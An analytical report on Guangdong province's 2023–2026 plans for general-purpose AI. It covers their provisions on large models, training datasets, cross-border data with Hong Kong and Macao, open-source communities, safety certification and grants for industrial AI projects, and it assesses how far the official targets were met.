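# Large models and training data in Guangdong's plans for general-purpose AI

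## The 2023 plan for general-purpose AI

Guangdong, on China's southern coast, has the largest economy of any Chinese province and is home to the technology companies Huawei and Tencent. In November 2023 its government published a plan to make the province a national leader in what it calls general-purpose AI (通用人工智能), and it has issued four more plans since. The plans cover large AI models, the data and computing power used to train them, and their use in industry, especially in factories.

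### Models, data and filing

A large model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. In training, a text model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a text, and the training software adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. *多模态大模型的实践与思考*, a set of slides from the Chinese Academy of Sciences (Zhu 朱, 2024), puts the size of such models at a few billion to several hundred billion parameters and their training data at trillions of text fragments. One training run can occupy thousands of processors for months. The trained model can handle many different tasks, including some it was not separately trained for.

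A foundation model is a large, broadly trained model that other developers build on. An industry model (行业大模型) is built or adapted for a single sector, such as shipbuilding or home appliances, usually by training a foundation model further on that sector's documents and measurements. A corpus (语料) is the body of material used to train a model. The China Software Testing Center's (中国软件评测中心) *人工智能大语言模型技术发展研究报告（2024年）* (2024) links the breadth and depth of a model's knowledge to the richness and quality of its data, which helps explain why Guangdong's plans for models also cover data.

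Under a separate national requirement called filing (备案), a company must register a generative AI service with the internet regulator before offering it to the Chinese public. A province can help companies file but cannot waive the requirement.

### How a provincial plan works

The plans are instructions from the provincial government to the offices beneath it, not laws. The Guangdong Provincial Government's *Several Policies and Measures of Guangdong Province for Energizing Enterprises* (2023), though on a different subject, takes the usual form of a notice sent to city governments and provincial departments "for your implementation". Departments then divide the work. The province's *“数字湾区”建设任务分工表*, the task table for a related scheme to link services and data with Hong Kong and Macao, lists 60 tasks and the departments responsible for each. It requires departments and localities to set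 deadlines and report regularly on progress. Some tasks reappear in yearly work lists. Southcn's *Launching the "Robot+" action* reported that the province's data bureau included support for developing, filing and using large models among its 50 tasks for 2025.

Much of the money comes from lower levels of government. Guangzhou, the provincial capital, cited the 2023 plan as a basis for its own plan, *广州市促进人工智能产业链高质量发展行动方案（2024—2026年）*, which it released in draft for comment. The city proposed issuing up to 100 million yuan a year in vouchers for renting computing power, with a limit of 3 million yuan per company. It also proposed up to 1.5 million yuan for a firm whose filed model had at least five commercial uses and more than 10 million yuan in completed contracts.

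Companies have no duties under these plans. Officials can only attract them with funds, computing power, data or customers, so the verbs in a Chinese plan matter. "Build" (建设) gives an office a specific job, while an office told to "encourage" (鼓励) or "explore" (探索) can comply and still achieve very little.

### The sequence of plans

Guangdong already had an AI action plan for 2022–2025 when large models became a policy subject. In October 2023 the industry department (广东省工业和信息化厅, 2023), the provincial office for industry and information technology, invoked that older plan in a call for showcase AI projects, and described large models as the representative AI technology. The newer series began a month later:

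- November 2023: the Implementation Opinions on building a leading area for general-purpose AI (关于加快建设通用人工智能产业创新引领地的实施意见), from the provincial government itself, set the general direction and targets for 2025.
- June 2024: the Guangdong Provincial Government's *Certain Measures of Guangdong Province for Empowering Thousands of Industries* (2024), from the government's General Office, aimed mainly at raising computing power by 50% between 2025 and 2027, and also covered Chinese-language datasets.
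- March 2025: a set of policy measures for AI and robotics, again from the General Office, offered public money for research, for successful firms and for showcase uses.
- October 2025: the General Office issued a plan for AI in manufacturing for 2025–2027, which, according to the news item *Guangdong* (2025), includes support for national test bases in Shenzhen and Dongguan.
- April 2026: an action plan from the General Office, which the Hong Kong trade body HKTDC summarised in *Guangdong Unveils Action Plan for AI-Powered Development Across All Scenarios*, lists 63 applications in seven areas, from scientific research to public well-being.

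### What the 2023 Opinions contain

The province published the Opinions on its website on 13 November 2023, according to *Guangdong to establish national hub for the AI industry by 2025* (Qiu, 2023). The details below come from press summaries, not the official text. The fullest summary is in *多地竞跑AI大模型赛道* (Qi 齐, 2023), an article in the trade paper *China Electronics News* that compares local large-model policies.

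The plan has 22 measures in five areas, which the financial news site Anue (鉅亨網) lists as computing power, technical innovation, trusted data in the Greater Bay Area, industrial clusters and an "innovation ecosystem". The Greater Bay Area is the official name for Hong Kong, Macao and nine Guangdong cities. Guangzhou and Shenzhen are to lead, and the rest of the province is to follow.

The plan is most specific about what to build for computing power. Xinhua's (新华社) *广东探索打造大湾区数据特区* mentions domestically designed chips and their programming tools, a national centre for dispatching computing jobs, and a central role in a planned "China Computing Network". Guangdong aimed to rank first in China in AI computing power by 2025.

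The Opinions pledge to pursue breakthroughs in the key technology of large language models, Global Times reported. A more specific clause, according to Qi, calls for models that combine several kinds of data, such as text and images, with specialist knowledge, so that they can handle complicated work in one industry. Under the plan, officials publish lists of uses for which AI is wanted, developers try to meet those needs, and the difficulties they run into become the next research problems. The named fields are manufacturing, medicine, education, finance and science. Government is also to be a customer, through a joint laboratory with leading companies for models that do administrative work and a shared platform on which public bodies run AI.

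This was a sensible but modest choice for a province of factories. A department can publish a list of uses or set up a laboratory and report the task done, but producing a good model depends on companies that the Opinions do not bind. Qi reports that Shanghai promised model developers up to 10% off the rent of computing power, and that Chengdu and Ningxia announced yearly vouchers of up to 10 million and 40 million yuan respectively. For Guangdong, the same article lists only facilities and institutions, with no sums.

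Open algorithms receive even less attention. "Open-source algorithms" (算法开源) is one of four phrases the Opinions use to describe the desired end state, along with connected computing power, merged data and a flowering of applications. The press summaries mention no measure to support it, such as a duty to release models, a licence or a public repository. They do mention a platform for trading computing power and algorithms, but owners who want to sell an algorithm have little reason to give it away. Guangzhou's draft was more specific, offering to reimburse up to 30% of the cost of an open-source platform or community, capped at 10 million yuan.

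The summaries of the 2023 plan cover rules and infrastructure for moving data but include no figure for the amount of training data. The target of 50 high-quality datasets comes from the 2024 Measures.

The Opinions also provide for supervision that varies with an application's risk, setting and reach, with different regimes for high, medium and low risk. Officials are to monitor hazards from general-purpose AI, set up a platform against AI-assisted fraud, and draft safety norms on subjects including ethics, employment and privacy.

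### What "general-purpose AI" means here

English speakers often translate 通用人工智能 as "artificial general intelligence", the usual name for a machine that matches people across most intellectual work. The Beijing city government uses that term, with the abbreviation AGI, in the English text of its own 2023 measures, the first of which is about the supply of computing power (Beijing Municipal Government, 2023).

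In Guangdong's plan, "general-purpose AI" covers existing large models and products built on them. Anue reported that at the launch in November 2023 Qu Xiaojie, a deputy head of the industry department, said general-purpose AI was already giving marked results across the province, which makes sense only if the term includes existing systems. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), researchers at a provincial science-information institute, also describe ChatGPT and its Chinese counterparts as "general AI" in *基于ChatGPT的通用人工智能发展情况及对广东的启示*, and ask what Guangdong should learn from them. The plan's reported targets fit this meaning too, since they concern computing power, applications, revenue and firms, and none sets a level of machine ability.

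The term can still carry its wider meaning of human-level AI. Zhu's slides present large models as opening a way towards general AI, which implies that general AI is still to come. An official who uses the term may well have both meanings in mind. But the 22 measures don't fund human-level AI, and no one could have checked for it at the end of 2025.

### The data special zone

The most unusual proposal in the Opinions is a "data special zone" (数据特区) for the Greater Bay Area, a name that recalls the special economic zones of the 1980s. It addresses the legal difficulty of moving data between Hong Kong, Macao and the mainland, which belong to one country but have three legal systems and three customs territories. Fu (符, 2023), in *粵港澳大灣區數據要素跨境流動研究*, also lists weak market mechanisms and weak technical foundations as obstacles, and describes a three-way dilemma in which a government cannot have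 full control over data protection, full data security and free movement of data across borders all at once.

The task table for the "Digital Bay Area" includes plans for southern data to go north and northern data to go south, though nearly every one of the relevant clauses begins with "explore" or "support". Records for everyday public services come first: social security, household registration, education, medical care, pensions and transport. For these the province would try out a whitelist, under which data could cross the border if they were in an approved catalogue or if the person concerned agreed. Qualified commercial banks could test transfers of their internal data. Medical and other research data could move for joint projects after review, with special arrangements in Hetao, a science park on the Shenzhen–Hong Kong border. The table also includes the idea of an "offshore" data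 centre to serve all three territories.

Wei Wentao, then a deputy head of the provincial data bureau, told Qi that the province planned a "trusted data space," which is supposed to ease the legal problem. It would use privacy computing, a family of methods that let one party run calculations on another's records without seeing them.

Deng writes in *Guangdong authorities unveil new data transfer guidelines* that the official purpose is to remove blockages in supply chains and data sharing. Model training is at most one of several uses, but it could still benefit. A hospital in Hong Kong and one in Guangzhou might train a diagnostic model on data from both sets of patients, and a mainland developer might get research or financial material that it cannot now obtain. Privacy computing can let a developer train on records that stay where they are, but it does not produce a corpus that other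 developers can inspect, clean and reuse.

The zone has so far been set up piecemeal. *Innovation Path of "Point-to-Surface Interaction" in the Nested Structure* (Li, Jiang and Zhang, 2025) describes national data-export rules with special local rules nested inside them, on trial in Hetao, Nansha, Qianhai and Hengqin, the four sites named in the Opinions. The province has drawn up "negative list" rules for the free-trade zone and Hetao. Only data on the list need a security assessment or, in less sensitive cases, a filed standard contract or a certificate before they leave the mainland. In September 2025 Hengqin hosted the signing of an initiative on cross-border data and a digital trade hub with Macao, according to Newsgd's *Hengqin hosts policy briefing on cross-border data and AI regulations*.

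The physical infrastructure has advanced further. According to Li Qiuling (黎, 2026), in *港科大熊辉：全产业链加持，广东AI大有可为*, the data-centre cluster at Shaoguan, in the north of the province, has 170,000 standard racks and its own fibre line to Hong Kong, fast enough for cross-border training jobs. But in that June 2026 interview, Xiong Hui, a professor at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology's Guangzhou campus, was still urging the authorities to build a "digital special zone" and break down the barriers to data. Two and a half years after the Opinions, there were pilots and cables but not yet the single regime that the name suggests.

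### Targets and results

For 2025, the Opinions targeted a core AI industry of more than 300 billion yuan (about 41 billion US dollars at the time) and more than 2,000 companies. According to a white paper summarised in *How is general AI being established in Guangdong?* by Wang and Sun (王 and 孙), the core industry reached nearly 180 billion yuan in 2023, up about 18% on the year, and Guangdong had over 1,500 core AI companies by September 2024.

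According to official figures, the province met both targets. Shenzhen Government Online's *Guangdong hosts first AI application matchmaking conference in Shenzhen* (2026) gives the industry's size at the end of 2025 as over 300 billion yuan, with over 2,000 core companies. Zheng (2026), in *Guangdong to scale up future industry drive*, quotes a provincial planning official who put the industry at roughly a quarter of the national total.

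Growth towards those figures was uneven. Going from 180 to 300 billion in two years takes growth of about 29% a year, but the reported rise for 2025 was over 40%. If the final total was only a little above 300 billion, the 2024 total was about 214 billion, a rise of about 19% that year. Most of the gain therefore came in the last year before the deadline. The company count also rose abruptly. In *Guangdong unveils three-year AI manufacturing plan* (2025), from October 2025, a provincial official spoke of over 1,600 core AI companies, while the official count for November, which Li Qiuling cites, was over 2,000. Some 400 new firms in a month is unlikely. An out-of-date figure in October or a wider definition in November is a better explanation, but the published numbers are not enough to tell which.

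The announcements don't define the "core" AI industry. In Chinese planning, the term normally covers the business of making AI, including chips, software, models and intelligent devices, but not the much larger industries that use it. Statisticians choose where to draw the line. Shenzhen Government Online calls the total "output value", while other reports use only the word "scale". Guangzhou's 2024 draft still listed setting statistical boundaries for the AI industry chain as a task to be done.

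Even with a firm definition, the total would measure sales, not the quality of models. It rises when a company in Shenzhen ships more AI chips, whatever models run on them, but not when a laboratory releases a better model for free. *AI产业突破3000亿，广东应如何优化营商环境？* (Hang 杭, 2026) counts 122 models that have completed filing, but this number doesn't measure quality either, because filing is permission to offer a service and involves no ranking. In the interview with Li Qiuling, Xiong praised the province's hardware but said it lacked a general-purpose large model of its own. Taken literally, that is hard to reconcile with Tencent's Hunyuan models, which the provincial official in October 2025 had named beside Huawei's Ascend chips as leading the local industry. Still, Xiong is a well-placed observer who held this view in the year after the 300 billion target was met, and the industry total does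 not contradict it.

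## The 2024 measures on datasets, models and open source

In June 2024, seven months after the Opinions, the Guangdong Provincial Government issued 45 measures, many with a numerical target and a deadline. Most concern hardware and products. By 2027 the province wanted computing power above 60 EFLOPS (one EFLOPS is a billion billion calculations a second), more than 500 uses of AI, and production of over 100 million AI phones. It also wanted a core AI industry of more than 440 billion yuan, equal to 3.3% of the province's 2023 GDP according to Chen's *China's Guangdong unveils initiatives to boost AI industry*.

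Measures 5, 6 and 7 cover datasets, models and open source. In the English translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, nearly every sentence begins "We must", even where the duty is only to "encourage".

| Measure | Task | Verb | Who acts | Target for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Public datasets and trusted data spaces from government records | build | government | none |
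| 5 | Trials of public data operations in strong local industries | support | localities | none |
| 5 | Chinese corpora for particular industries | encourage | companies | none |
| 5 | High-quality industry datasets | build | not stated | more than 50 |
| 6 | General and industry large models | accelerate | not stated | none |
| 6 | Small and medium-sized models | support | not stated | none |
| 6 | "Independently controllable" large-model products | support | not stated | none |
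| 6 | Catalogue of products and services | publish | not stated | none |
| 6 | Algorithm products that serve as demonstrations | create | not stated | 100 |
| 7 | Pool of original foundation models | establish | not stated | none |
| 7 | Open-source community for large models | encourage | not stated | none |
| 7 | One-stop open-source service system | basically establish | not stated | in place |

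None of the three measures specifies a budget or a responsible department, so the text does not show which office would be accountable if the province missed its target of 50 datasets by the end of 2027. Under measure 39, a provincial leading group on manufacturing handles coordination. Measure 40 includes a promise of stronger financial support but no amount.

### Data from government and companies

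Measure 5 responds to a shortage of Chinese corpora. *突破人工智能大模型的“数据瓶颈”* (李, 冯 and 黄, 2025) describes these corpora as lacking in both quantity and quality, and proposes a national platform to manage them.

The measure is firmest on records that officials already hold. Officials are to combine data from separate government systems, build public datasets from it, and create trusted data spaces like the one planned for the data special zone. City governments get support for testing "public data operations", which usually means that an approved operator turns official records into data products.

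Companies hold most of the factory data, but Measure 5 only "encourages" them to share it. *工业高质量数据集研究报告* (China Academy of Industrial Internet, 2025) lists the main reasons they have to hold back: production settings are trade secrets, ownership becomes unclear once several firms are involved, and a supplier can't easily trace what happens to data after handing it over. Measure 5 also offers companies no payment for sharing their data, though good data can be sold. The Academy cites a supplier that charged a leading model developer nearly 10 million yuan for one project of custom industrial training data.

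### How factory records become a training dataset

The Academy divides the technical work into eight stages, from design to maintenance. According to a People's Daily report that Xinhua republished, the National Data Administration, China's central data agency, reduced the method to four stages in November 2026: defining the need, governing the data, expert labelling and quality testing.

One of the Academy's examples is a plate mill at Nanjing Iron and Steel, in Jiangsu province. The mill presses hot slabs into steel plate, and its control system predicts the force on the rolls. Its imported model came within 10% of the true force about 84% of the time, and was less accurate after a change of rolls or steel grade. The engineers therefore first specified the training data a better model would need, which had to cover ordinary and special steels, small batches, steady running and the periods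 after a change.

They then collected measurements from every stage of production, including the steel's chemical composition, the casting speed, the furnace temperature and the thickness of the slab as it entered the mill. Some sensors take readings much more often than the plant's other systems, so the engineers had to align the readings in time. They also tied each record to its slab's identity number, which a model needs to connect a furnace temperature with the force that the same piece of steel later required.

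Permission was fairly simple because the data came from the company's own plant. The specification still called for physically separate storage for core process data, masked order numbers and supplier codes, and random codes in place of steel grade names. Permission is harder for government records, because a hospital or transport authority may hold information that people gave for a different purpose, and removing their names does not always hide their identities. Another question is who may profit from the result. The *Implementation Plan for the Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial Datasets* (2026), an April draft from the National Data Administration, proposes to explore separating the rights to hold, use and commercially operate data.

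Data cleaning at the mill took three passes. Metallurgical rules identified physically implausible values, statistical tests identified obvious outliers, and a machine-learning method searched for subtler anomalies. The finished dataset had 122 variables and more than 5 million records.

A label is the answer that a model is trained to give. At the mill, the label was the true rolling force, which an instrument had already recorded. Other factories need people to supply the labels. In the Academy's example of a machine-tool workshop, software first sorts vibration recordings into start-up, steady cutting, slowing down and abnormal vibration. Engineers with maintenance experience correct the result, labellers check one another's work, and specialists review a sample of at least 5%. Examples of rare faults are also hard to collect, because a well-run factory produces few of them. The Academy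 describes a car-parts maker that had only 300 photographs of flawed engine blocks and needed a generative model to make 1,500 more. Engineers then have to test whether training on the artificial images makes a model more or less accurate.

The last stage is to train a model and look at its mistakes. The Nanjing team added or dropped variables in response to the errors, cleaned the data again and retrained. The new system came within 10% of the true force at least 95% of the time, and the yield of finished plate rose by 0.2%. Nanjing Iron and Steel helped write the Academy's report, so these figures are not independent. The mill changed its model and its data at the same time, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gain came from the dataset.

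### What "high-quality" means and who decides

The 2024 Measures use the term "high-quality" without defining it. More than a year later, the Academy, working under the guidance of the national industry ministry, found that the concept of a high-quality industrial dataset was still unclear and that the standards for grading and classifying such datasets were incomplete. Existing standards included a 2018 national standard on general data quality and an industry association's 2025 standard for AI datasets. The Academy thought they put too little emphasis on factors that determine whether a factory model works, such as consistent labelling, up-to-date records and a realistic range of operating conditions.

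The Academy's own proposal divides ten criteria, including accuracy, completeness, balance and legal compliance, into 30 narrower ones. Assessors choose the criteria that fit the use and give each a weight. This is sensible because a dataset for spotting scratches and one for predicting when a bearing will fail need different strengths. But two assessors could choose different weights and reach different verdicts on the same data. The Academy also sorts datasets into five levels by how widely they can be used, from a single machine to a whole industrial supply chain, so a level-five dataset may still be of lower quality than a level-one dataset.

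The National Data Administration's 2026 draft took a more practical approach, defining a high-quality dataset as a processed collection that developers can use directly to train AI and that improves the resulting models or products. "Industrial" in the draft's title translates 行业, which covers any sector, including healthcare and tourism. Improvement is a good test, but it depends on the model and the task, and the definition sets no minimum gain. The draft also called for national standards on formats, labelling and quality evaluation, and for shared assessments under the slogan "one evaluation, nationwide mutual recognition". The final plan followed in June 2026, and People's Posts and Telecommunications News' *National Data Administration Launches Six Major Actions* (2026) lists better quality among the plan's six areas of action.

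In July 2026 Liu Liehong, the head of the agency, still described national standards on format, quality evaluation and labelling as the next step, as 张 (2026) reported in *国家数据局局长刘烈宏*. Liu argued that making every department and company store data in one format would cost too much, and preferred common rules that would make data usable across different systems. The national guide to data standards, *国家数据标准体系建设指南*, set a goal of at least 30 basic standards by the end of 2026, including some on training datasets. Its goals also included a group of outside bodies able to evaluate data. Without agreed standards and recognised evaluators, an organisation that builds a dataset can largely decide for itself whether to call it high-quality.

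China had about 120,000 "high-quality datasets" by the end of June 2026, according to Xinhua's *China builds around 120,000 high-quality datasets* (2026). Their combined volume was more than 1,565 petabytes, or roughly 13 terabytes each on average. Guangdong's target of 50 would be one for every 2,400 in the national count, which is tiny if the province uses the same standard. It would be a serious commitment only if officials meant something more selective, such as large datasets that many firms in a sector could share, but the Measures don't specify a minimum size, a right of access or a test that datasets must pass.

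### The Cantonese corpus and other early results

The clearest example of a new language dataset in Guangdong is AI-DimSum, a collection of Cantonese text, speech, images and video. Most people in Guangzhou and Hong Kong speak Cantonese, but developers have little Cantonese data to train models on. *Developing and Utilizing a Large-Scale Cantonese Dataset for Multi-Tasking*, by Jiang, Truong and colleagues, counts more than 85 million native speakers but still classes Cantonese as a low-resource language. The paper attributes this to the dominance of Mandarin, the variety of ways to encode and type Cantonese, and overseas speakers' habit of using English.

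AI-DimSum, a Cantonese corpus platform, launched at Guangzhou University in December 2025. It has over one million words of processed text, more than 3,000 hours of annotated speech and 10,000 images of the region's culture, according to *AI-DimSum launches as world's first Cantonese corpus platform* (He, 2025). The speech is more valuable than the text. A million words is about a millionth of the text used to train a large language model, so it could help to adapt or test a model but not to train one from scratch. The platform also has a Cantonese safety lexicon and over 200,000 questions for safety assessment, which could help companies whose products must handle Cantonese slang as well as standard Mandarin.

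This work has local origins separate from measure 5. In 2024 Guangzhou's federation of social sciences and Guangzhou University founded a laboratory for Cantonese corpora and model evaluation. Its 2025 call for projects (粤语语料库建设与大模型评测重点实验室, 2025) offered academic-scale research grants of 200,000 yuan for a major project and 30,000 to 50,000 yuan for an ordinary one. AI-DimSum fits the title of measure 5 well, since the title is about Chinese-language datasets, but it is less clear that a collection built around a language and its culture would count towards a target for *industry* datasets.

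The province has also tried to find and reward data work. In 2025 the industry department (广东省工业和信息化厅, 2025) passed on a national call for exemplary AI cases, with high-quality datasets as one category. This category covered datasets of general and specialist industry knowledge, as well as datasets for initial training, testing and compliance. The Guangdong round of a national data competition, which Shenzhen hosted in 2026, had a target of at least 100 good "data solutions", according to 广东省数据要素产业协会's *2026年“数据要素×”大赛广东分赛参赛指南* (2026). A solution may use an existing dataset without producing a new one that others can train on.

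### Models and algorithm products

Measure 6 covers general-purpose large models and industry models but sets no target for either. The 2027 target is 100 "algorithm products" with a demonstration effect, which is a much broader category. A product might be a large model, a program that schedules deliveries or a camera system that finds flaws in cloth, so the province could reach 100 without producing a strong foundation model.

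The support for small and medium-sized models suits Guangdong. A model with fewer parameters needs less memory and computing power, so a factory can run it on its own machines and keep its production data on site. Small models can also run on phones and computers, which the province makes in large numbers. Measure 14, on AI phones, calls for lightweight models inside the operating system, and measure 15 calls for personal models on computers that learn from a user's files without sending them to a remote server.

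"Independently controllable" (自主可控) is a common phrase in Chinese technology policy for products that foreign suppliers or governments cannot cut off. The measure is to "support" research on such large-model products and to build tools around the main domestic AI frameworks, the software programmers use to build and train models. It doesn't specify how much of a product must be Chinese. A model that a Shenzhen company trained on American chips might or might not qualify, depending on whether officials consider only the model or also everything used to build it.

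The catalogue is the easiest task to complete. If someone checks the entries, it could help a manufacturer that has no way to compare dozens of suppliers, but the measure includes no criteria for admission.

Filing figures roughly show how supply has grown. Guangdong had 195 filed models by September 2026 (南都大数据研究院, 2026, *场景够密，服务够近*). By 4 December, when 35 received their certificates, it had 266, the second-highest total in China (邹, 2026, *广东备案大模型数量达266款，位居全国第二*). More than 90% of the models in the September count were for particular industries, as 南都大数据研究院 reported from a survey by a filing-support laboratory and a provincial data-protection association. One of them answers shipyard engineers' technical questions and is already in use at several yards. The province is clearly producing the specialised models that measure 6 describes. But the figures don't show how many are good, and companies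 had commercial reasons to build them even without the measures.

### The open-source community

The heading of measure 7 is an instruction to "build" an open-source community for large models, but the text beneath it uses the verb "encourage". Officials themselves are to establish a pool of original foundation models, train developers and hold activities for the community's members. By 2027 they are to have "basically" established a one-stop service covering research, collaboration, deployment and demonstration.

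"Open source" can mean several things when applied to a model. With open weights, a developer publishes the trained parameters, so other people can run and adjust the model. To see what the model was trained on or repeat the training, they would also need the training data and the code that prepared the data and ran the training. Companies release these much less often, partly because of copyright and partly because the data is a commercial advantage.

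Under measure 7, users should be able to access models freely and openly, tune their parameters and develop applications. Open weights with a permissive licence are enough for all three. An appliance maker in Foshan could tune a model from the pool on repair manuals at far less cost than training its own. But the measure contains no commitment to publish training data or code, so a university checking whether the same model had absorbed biased or private material would get little help. The closest commitment is the promise of public datasets in measure 5, but developers in the pool are not required to use those datasets or to disclose what else they used.

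The pool also depends on companies' willingness to contribute. The province can host a model or pay for its computing, but the owner decides whether to release it and on what terms, as Huawei and Tencent do with their own models. The measure specifies no host, licence or founding members for the community. It directs officials to reduce "obstacles posed by non-technical factors", which might refer to legal risk, licensing or paperwork. The wording is so loose that even a little-used website could satisfy it in 2027.

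The National Data Administration went slightly further on data in its 2026 draft, though it also imposed no requirements. It encouraged intermediaries and public-interest institutions to offer basic datasets to society as public goods, and leading companies to open datasets to their industries.

### Safety certification

Under measure 41, which is mainly about industry standards, officials are to speed up the release of standards, rules and tools for certifying that large models comply with safety requirements, along with others for performance and for making models smaller. The translator notes that the Chinese word 安全 covers protection from both accidents and deliberate attack, so the clause could apply to a model that gives dangerous advice, one that leaks data, or both.

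The clause does not make certification compulsory. It names no certifying body, sets no level of risk at which a model would need a certificate, and provides no penalty for going without one. It calls for companies to help write the standards. Companies know the technology best, but they also have an interest in tests their products will pass, and the measure includes no role for independent researchers or the public.

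National filing remains the binding check, and Guangdong's practical effort has gone into helping companies through it. A joint laboratory for generative AI safety in the Greater Bay Area began work in 2025 and has since opened service centres in cities including Zhuhai, Shenzhen, Guangzhou and Shantou. At the laboratory's own showcase in October 2026, the head of a Guangzhou software company that uses its services credited it with setting industry safety standards, building a Cantonese corpus platform and supporting filing assessments, according to 南都大数据研究院. Standards and assessment support are close to what measure 41 calls for, even if the laboratory mainly attracts companies by offering a quicker route to market.

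## Models for factories: the 2025 and 2026 plans and their grants

The 2024 measures had no budget for models or datasets. In March 2025, the province's General Office issued 12 measures on AI and robotics, valid until the end of 2027, and specified funding amounts for some of the tasks.

| Purpose | Number of winners | Provincial money |
|---|---|---|
| National research projects | not stated | matching funds; sums of 100 million yuan or more decided case by case |
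| Manufacturing innovation centres | not stated | up to 50 million yuan (national) or 10 million (provincial) |
| Benchmark projects in industrial AI | up to 10 a year | up to 8 million yuan each |
| Open-source communities and centres | up to 5 a year | up to 30% of the previous year's running costs, at most 8 million yuan each |
| Leading a technical standard | not stated | up to 500,000 yuan (international), 300,000 (national) or 150,000 (industry) |
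| Datasets and corpora | not stated | no sum |

Benchmark projects (标杆项目) are finished industrial AI projects that the province selects as examples for other firms. At these rates, grants for benchmark projects can total at most 80 million yuan a year, and the open-source grants at most 40 million.

The open-source grant goes to operators of open-source communities or centres, which may offer shared computing, model evaluation, open training data and standard test sets. A company that releases a model's weights cannot receive it unless it also hosts such a platform. There is an instruction to build datasets but no separate grant for them. Some public money still supports them indirectly, because applicants for benchmark funding can count purchased data among their costs.

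### One application for a benchmark grant

A hypothetical AI company in Foshan has a model that helps ceramics factories set kiln temperatures and spot cracked tiles. In August 2025, it reads the industry department's call for benchmark projects and wants to apply.

Grant applicants must be registered in Guangdong but outside Shenzhen, which excludes many of the province's strongest AI companies. Shenzhen, whose finances are largely separate from the province's, may run a similar scheme of its own. AI firms and research institutes can apply as developers, and manufacturers in a second category for using AI well in their own plants. A corporate group may enter only one project, and in principle the project must not have received special provincial funding before.

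The call expects a company developing an industrial large model to build a standardised training dataset from data on equipment, production processes and quality standards. The company then develops a model for core tasks in the sector, such as tuning process settings or recognising defects, and keeps improving it with feedback from use. It must own the intellectual property in its product, have the product working in at least three industrial settings and have signed at least three contracts. Its data and foundation model must come from lawful sources.

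A developer that cannot meet this description can more easily qualify with an "application solution", which the same category covers and the call also labels an industrial agent (工业智能体). The label includes ordinary machine learning and computer vision, so a well-made inspection camera could qualify. Elsewhere, "agent" usually means a program that plans and carries out a task in several steps.

The application form asks for the model's parameter count, the chips and software used to train it, the hours of training and the size of any standardised dataset. A company may build on someone else's open-source model if it gives the model's name and country of origin. If it trained its own foundation model, it gives the filing date. The call also "encourages" the use of independently controllable chips and frameworks, a clause missing from the draft guidelines the department attached to an advance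 notice three weeks earlier.

The work must have started on or after 1 July 2022 and finished by 31 July 2025, and every invoice and payment must fall within those dates. An accounting firm audits the spending. The city's industry office then checks the application and ranks it against others from the city, and the province brings in experts for a competitive review. Inspectors visit at least 30% of the projects that pass. A company that cheats must return the money and may be barred from applying for five years.

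The grant covers up to 30% of eligible costs before tax and is, in principle, between 3 million and 8 million yuan. If the Foshan company had spent 20 million yuan on eligible items, it could receive up to 6 million. At 8 million yuan of spending, 30% would be only 2.4 million, below the minimum, so in practice an applicant needs about 10 million yuan of eligible spending. Successful applicants may still receive less than the full amount, because the department also considers its annual budget and how each city has used earlier funds.

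Eligible items include computing hardware, cloud rental, software, outside developers, system integration, datasets and data processing. No category covers the wages of the company's own engineers, and the call expressly excludes the hours they spend adapting the system. This is an odd way to support model development, which depends heavily on skilled staff. If two companies produced equally good models, the one that bought more from outside suppliers could claim more.

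### What payment after completion changes

The Foshan company carried nearly all the risk. If its model had failed to find cracks, or no factory had wanted it, the province would have paid nothing. The company also had to finance up to three years of work before it could apply.

The 2025 grant could hardly have caused a project to begin, because the department issued its advance notice on 31 July, the last day on which a project could finish. Some firms may have sped up work already under way after the March measures announced awards of up to 8 million yuan, but the detailed funding rules were still awaiting approval when the advance notice went out. Later rounds could have more influence if companies come to expect them, though a firm would be unwise to borrow in expectation of a grant when there are at most ten awards.

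These terms favour companies with cash, existing customers and staff who can assemble audits and contracts quickly. The advance notice warned that firms would have little time to prepare, and the final call gave them 12 days to meet the cities' deadline. A young company with a promising model and no money would get more from computing vouchers, which lower its costs while it is still training.

Paying grants after projects are complete makes sense for finding examples that other factories can copy, because officials can inspect a working system and speak to its users, which they can't do with a proposal. Paying afterward is much less useful for financing models that would not otherwise exist.

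The form could also produce unusually candid evidence of AI's effects. Manufacturers must report annual savings, added revenue and the change in output or quality after introducing AI, as well as the number of full-time jobs the project removed, which the form classes as a social cost.

### The two lists of April 2025

Under the 2023 Opinions, officials were to publish the uses they wanted AI for, and developers were to respond. In April 2025 the province published a list for each side.

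On 19 April, the office coordinating the March measures listed 30 types of use it wanted, ten of them in manufacturing. In electronics, for example, it proposed models that link a component's material mix and processing settings to its performance. A factory could then predict what share of its parts would be good and adjust the settings. It also proposed optimising the layout of integrated circuits and predicting their power consumption and signal delay.

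Eight days earlier, the industry department had published its first list of suppliers, with 50 entries: 13 devices, eight industry models and 29 "application solutions". Companies applied, cities recommended them and experts chose the winners. The department asked cities to publicise and support the winners, but offered no prize money.

Few of the eight models are clearly for factories. One is a process model from Guangzhou Boyite (博依特), and the model's name suggests that it helps with production settings. Guangdong Zhiye's (知业) entry is a "lean" AI platform, and "lean" is a term from factory management. KingMed Diagnostics, a Guangzhou laboratory company, has a model for medical testing, and the cybersecurity company Sangfor has one for computer security. The others include models for tourism and for teaching physics, chemistry and biology.

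The list gives each model's name and developer but does not describe the training data or report any measured results. A factory manager could learn from it that experts had approved Boyite's model, but not whether the model saves material or energy. At least three of the eight developers, including Sangfor, are Shenzhen companies, which the August call excluded.

The solutions have more to do with production. Judging by their titles, about eight of the 29 are for factories, including systems for inspecting batteries, managing textile dyeing and making aluminium casting safer. Others are for writing credit reports or managing pig farms.

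### The October 2025 manufacturing plan

The General Office's action plan for AI in manufacturing came out on 21 October 2025 and runs to 2027. At the plan's launch, Qu Xiaojie of the industry department said that Guangdong has all 31 major categories of manufacturing and accounts for about an eighth of the country's total output (*Guangdong unveils three-year AI manufacturing plan*).

The plan concentrates on electronics, smart home appliances, cars and robots. The province wants "several" industry-specific large models and task-specific small models for these sectors, according to Shenzhen Government Online's *Guangdong's AI manufacturing plan targets over 20 billion yuan investment by 2027* (2025). It also wants industrial datasets and collections of industrial knowledge. Press accounts of the plan give no target number for models or datasets. By contrast, Shanghai's *上海市加快推动“AI+制造”发展的实施方案*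 (2025), from two months earlier, set three-year targets of ten benchmark industry models and 3,000 manufacturers using AI.

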